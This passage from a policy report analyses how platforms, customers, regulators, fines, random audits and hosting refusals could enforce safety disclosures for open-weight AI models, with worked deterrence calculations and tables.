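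Openness alone doesn't explain the loss. Xu and colleagues compared the models with Python software packages, scoring each package's licence from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (most restrictive). The average score fell from 1 to 0.42 over two steps and then levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a model's terms are restated only if the person who modifies it chooses to do so.

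They also simulated three rules a platform could adopt. Two made a copy inherit its terms from earlier models, and neither helped when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of the models with missing information. Many of those models had no ancestor with a clear licence, so there was nothing to inherit. The third rule required a definite declaration for every model the platform checked, with "restricted" as the default. When the platform enforced it for 75% of those models, outsiders could trace restrictions through about 20 rounds on average instead of seven, though individual simulations ranged from eight to more than 30.

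Safety disclosures would probably get lost in much the same way, since they usually sit in the same model card as the licence. A platform could require each uploader to name the base model or declare that there isn't one. It could then link the copy to the original disclosure automatically. Hugging Face already has a field for the base model but relies on uploaders to fill it in, according to its *Model Cards*.

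Developers can't rely on licences to enforce disclosure standards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes models that started under a non-commercial licence and reappeared under one that lets anyone sell them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that American courts have also been sceptical of terms that users could see only by following a link.

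### Large customers

A company or government can refuse to buy from a developer that publishes no disclosure, but this threat is weak when the model is free because there is no payment to withhold. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run gpt-oss on isolated, classified systems without any relationship with OpenAI. No government appears to require a safety disclosure before its staff use an open-weight model.

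Customers have more influence over developers that also sell hosted access or support. A government could require its contractors to use only models with complete disclosures. A contractor might not reveal which model its product contains, so the contract would have to require it to name the model.

Cloud companies may be better placed than ordinary customers to enforce disclosure. Microsoft offered gpt-oss through its cloud service as soon as OpenAI released it. If the main cloud companies refused to offer models that lack disclosures, the largest of those models would lose many users, because few organisations can run them on their own hardware. Small models would be unaffected because people can run them at home.

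### How large a fine has to be

Regulators can demand records and impose fines. A developer that considers only money will comply when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator both detects the breach and collects the fine, F is the fine, and G is what the developer gains by not complying. The gain includes the cost of the tests, the revenue from an earlier launch and the value of keeping a bad result quiet.

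The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is $1 million, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and about five minutes for one that earns $100 billion. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, which is about 11 days of revenue for either company and $15 million for the smaller one.

Suppose the smaller company could save $200,000 by skipping the required tests. Or suppose the tests would delay a new model by two weeks. If that model is expected to bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, the delay would cost about $1.9 million. The table shows how likely the company must think it is that it will pay the fine before complying becomes cheaper.

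| Gain from not complying | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (testing costs) | 20% | 7% | 1.3% |
| $1.9 million (two-week delay) | Never cheaper | 64% | 13% |

A $1 million fine is less than the estimated $1.9 million cost of a two-week delay, even if the company were certain to pay the fine. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the revenue would arrive later rather than be lost. But the fines in the table are maximums, and a regulator may ask for less.

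The chance of having to pay a fine matters as much as its size. Regular, moderate fines would deter a company more than a huge one it never expects to pay. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science displays the fines the US government could have imposed for missing clinical trial results next to those it has claimed.

The formula also assumes that developers weigh the expected fine when deciding whether to comply. A larger fine won't influence a university group that has never heard of the rule, but an upload form that can't be submitted with missing items will. Some companies comply to protect their reputations even when the expected fine is small.

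### Random audits

An auditor can compare a disclosure with training records, test logs and meeting minutes that outsiders never see. The auditor can refuse to confirm that the developer complied, but can't impose a fine. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one, so it would be safer for the regulator to assign auditors and choose which releases they examine.

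A few random audits can show that a problem exists. If 30% of disclosures are deficient, five audits have an 83% chance of finding at least one deficient disclosure (1 − 0.7⁵), and ten have a 97% chance. If only 10% were deficient, five audits would find one 41% of the time. Five clean audits wouldn't show that deficiencies are rare, because that result would still occur about 5% of the time if 45% of disclosures were deficient.

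The 83% is the regulator's chance of catching at least one developer, but each developer's incentive to comply depends on its own chance of being caught. If developers publish 200 covered models a year, five random audits check only 2.5% of them. With a $15 million fine, the expected penalty for a deficient disclosure is then $375,000. This exceeds the testing costs in the example but not the cost of the two-week delay. The regulator would need 26 audits a year to make the expected penalty exceed the cost of the delay, assuming that auditors always spot the deficiency and the regulator always imposes the full fine.

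The regulator could get more from the same five audits by drawing them from the 20 most capable models. The developer of each model would then face a 25% chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $3.75 million, about twice the cost of the delay. A few additional audits among the other 180 releases would keep their developers from assuming that they will never be audited.

### Public trackers

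A public tracker can only name the developers that owe a disclosure, as the Bennett Institute does for trial sponsors. It can't refuse a model or fine anyone, so a developer with no reputation to protect can ignore it.

A tracker could use a Hugging Face feature that lets anyone submit a model's score on a benchmark the platform supports. The score appears with a "community" label. If the platform added a tampering evaluation to those benchmarks, users could see an outsider's result beside the developer's. Users can also report a model, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A customer or regulator with the power to act could use either the score or the report as a lead.

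### Penalties when nobody can recall the weights

Downloaded copies stay in use whatever a regulator orders, so a sanction has to take effect before the release, apply to the developer's next release, or penalize the company itself.

| Sanction | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check before hosting | Stops a release with missing items | Doesn't detect false statements |
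| Notice with time to correct | Gets missing facts published late | Can't inform a release that has already happened |
| Escalating fines | Make the next breach more expensive | Don't reach developers that are anonymous or beyond the law |

The completeness check suits open weights best because it comes before the other checks. It is also cheap and catches the careless developers whom fines don't deter. A dishonest developer can pass it with invented numbers, so audits are also needed.

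Giving a developer notice and time to correct an incomplete disclosure helps only with some omissions. A contact address, a hash or a test result that the developer already has is still useful 30 days late, since a hospital may still be deciding whether to use the model. A test plan submitted after the developer has seen the results is useless. A regulator could therefore allow time to supply the other items but fine the developer immediately for a missing test plan.

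If each release counted as one violation under New York's law, a company that published four models in a year without the required reports would pay at most $10 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three). For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 2% of revenue, less than a single fine at the European maximum. Fines linked to revenue would not need to rise as much for repeat violations.

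Conditions on the next release may deter companies more than these fines would. A regulator could require a developer that broke the rule to deposit its next disclosure 30 days before publishing the weights and to give outside testers access during that time. On the assumptions used above, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $4.1 million. The condition would have to cover affiliated companies, or the developer could publish its next model through a new subsidiary. It would have no effect on a developer with no plans to release another model.

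### Developers abroad and anonymous uploaders

The main threat to a Chinese company beyond the reach of American fines is that Hugging Face or an American cloud company could refuse to host its model. The Chinese company could still publish the weights on ModelScope or its own website, where people abroad could download them, but fewer people abroad would probably find the model.

China may start to examine open-weight releases itself. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The Chinese government would be a powerful enforcer, but it could review models without telling the public anything. Relying on such a change would also be unwise. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight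 Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted a turn away from openness since early 2025, yet the releases have continued.

A common disclosure format may be easier to agree on than common limits on release. Tse and colleagues report that a leading Chinese standards body wants developers and open-source communities to strengthen their rules on risk disclosure. If American, European and Chinese platforms accepted the same registry entry, a developer would gain little by choosing one over another.

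A regulator cannot fine an uploader it cannot identify. Few people could train a frontier model anonymously, because it takes a data centre, so anonymous uploads are more likely to be modified or stolen copies. Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms as the natural place for identity checks. A platform could require one for any model above a certain size, or for any copy of a model that needed the fullest disclosure. Researchers with good reasons to hide their names could give them to the platform privately. An uploader who refused could still share the files directly between users' computers, without a host.

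Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes, and Casper and colleagues point out that several parties in different jurisdictions may have contributed to one model. A disclosure rule can divide responsibility more simply than a liability rule. The original developer is responsible for its own statements, including those about what the model could do after tampering, and each later uploader is responsible only for the changes it declares.

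### Closing models or moving to looser hosts

If only open-weight developers had to disclose safety information, some might keep their weights private to avoid the work. Applying similar rules to closed models, as the three American state laws do, removes much of that incentive. Open-weight developers would still have the extra work of tampering evaluations. If a developer kept a model closed because such an evaluation went badly, the rule would have worked as intended. But if the paperwork led a small group to keep a harmless model closed, the public would lose the benefits of openness with no gain in safety. This is a reason to keep the lowest tier of requirements very light.

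*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off open-weight models moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This objection is stronger against banning releases than against requiring a report, but it still applies when platforms refuse to host models without disclosures, because some uploaders will go elsewhere.

After the platform Civitai deleted image models that imitated real people, users uploaded copies to Hugging Face. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, archivists also built a website where anyone could find a copy by entering the deleted model's name, old address or SHA-256 hash.

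Platforms could use the same hashes to block copies of models that another platform had removed. Changing a single number in the weights would defeat the block, so platforms would also have to check new uploads for similarity to the removed models, which is slower and less certain. A company that sells services around its models has more to lose by leaving the main platforms than Civitai's archivists did, so refusing to host models is likely to work better on commercial developers than on people who share modified copies for free.
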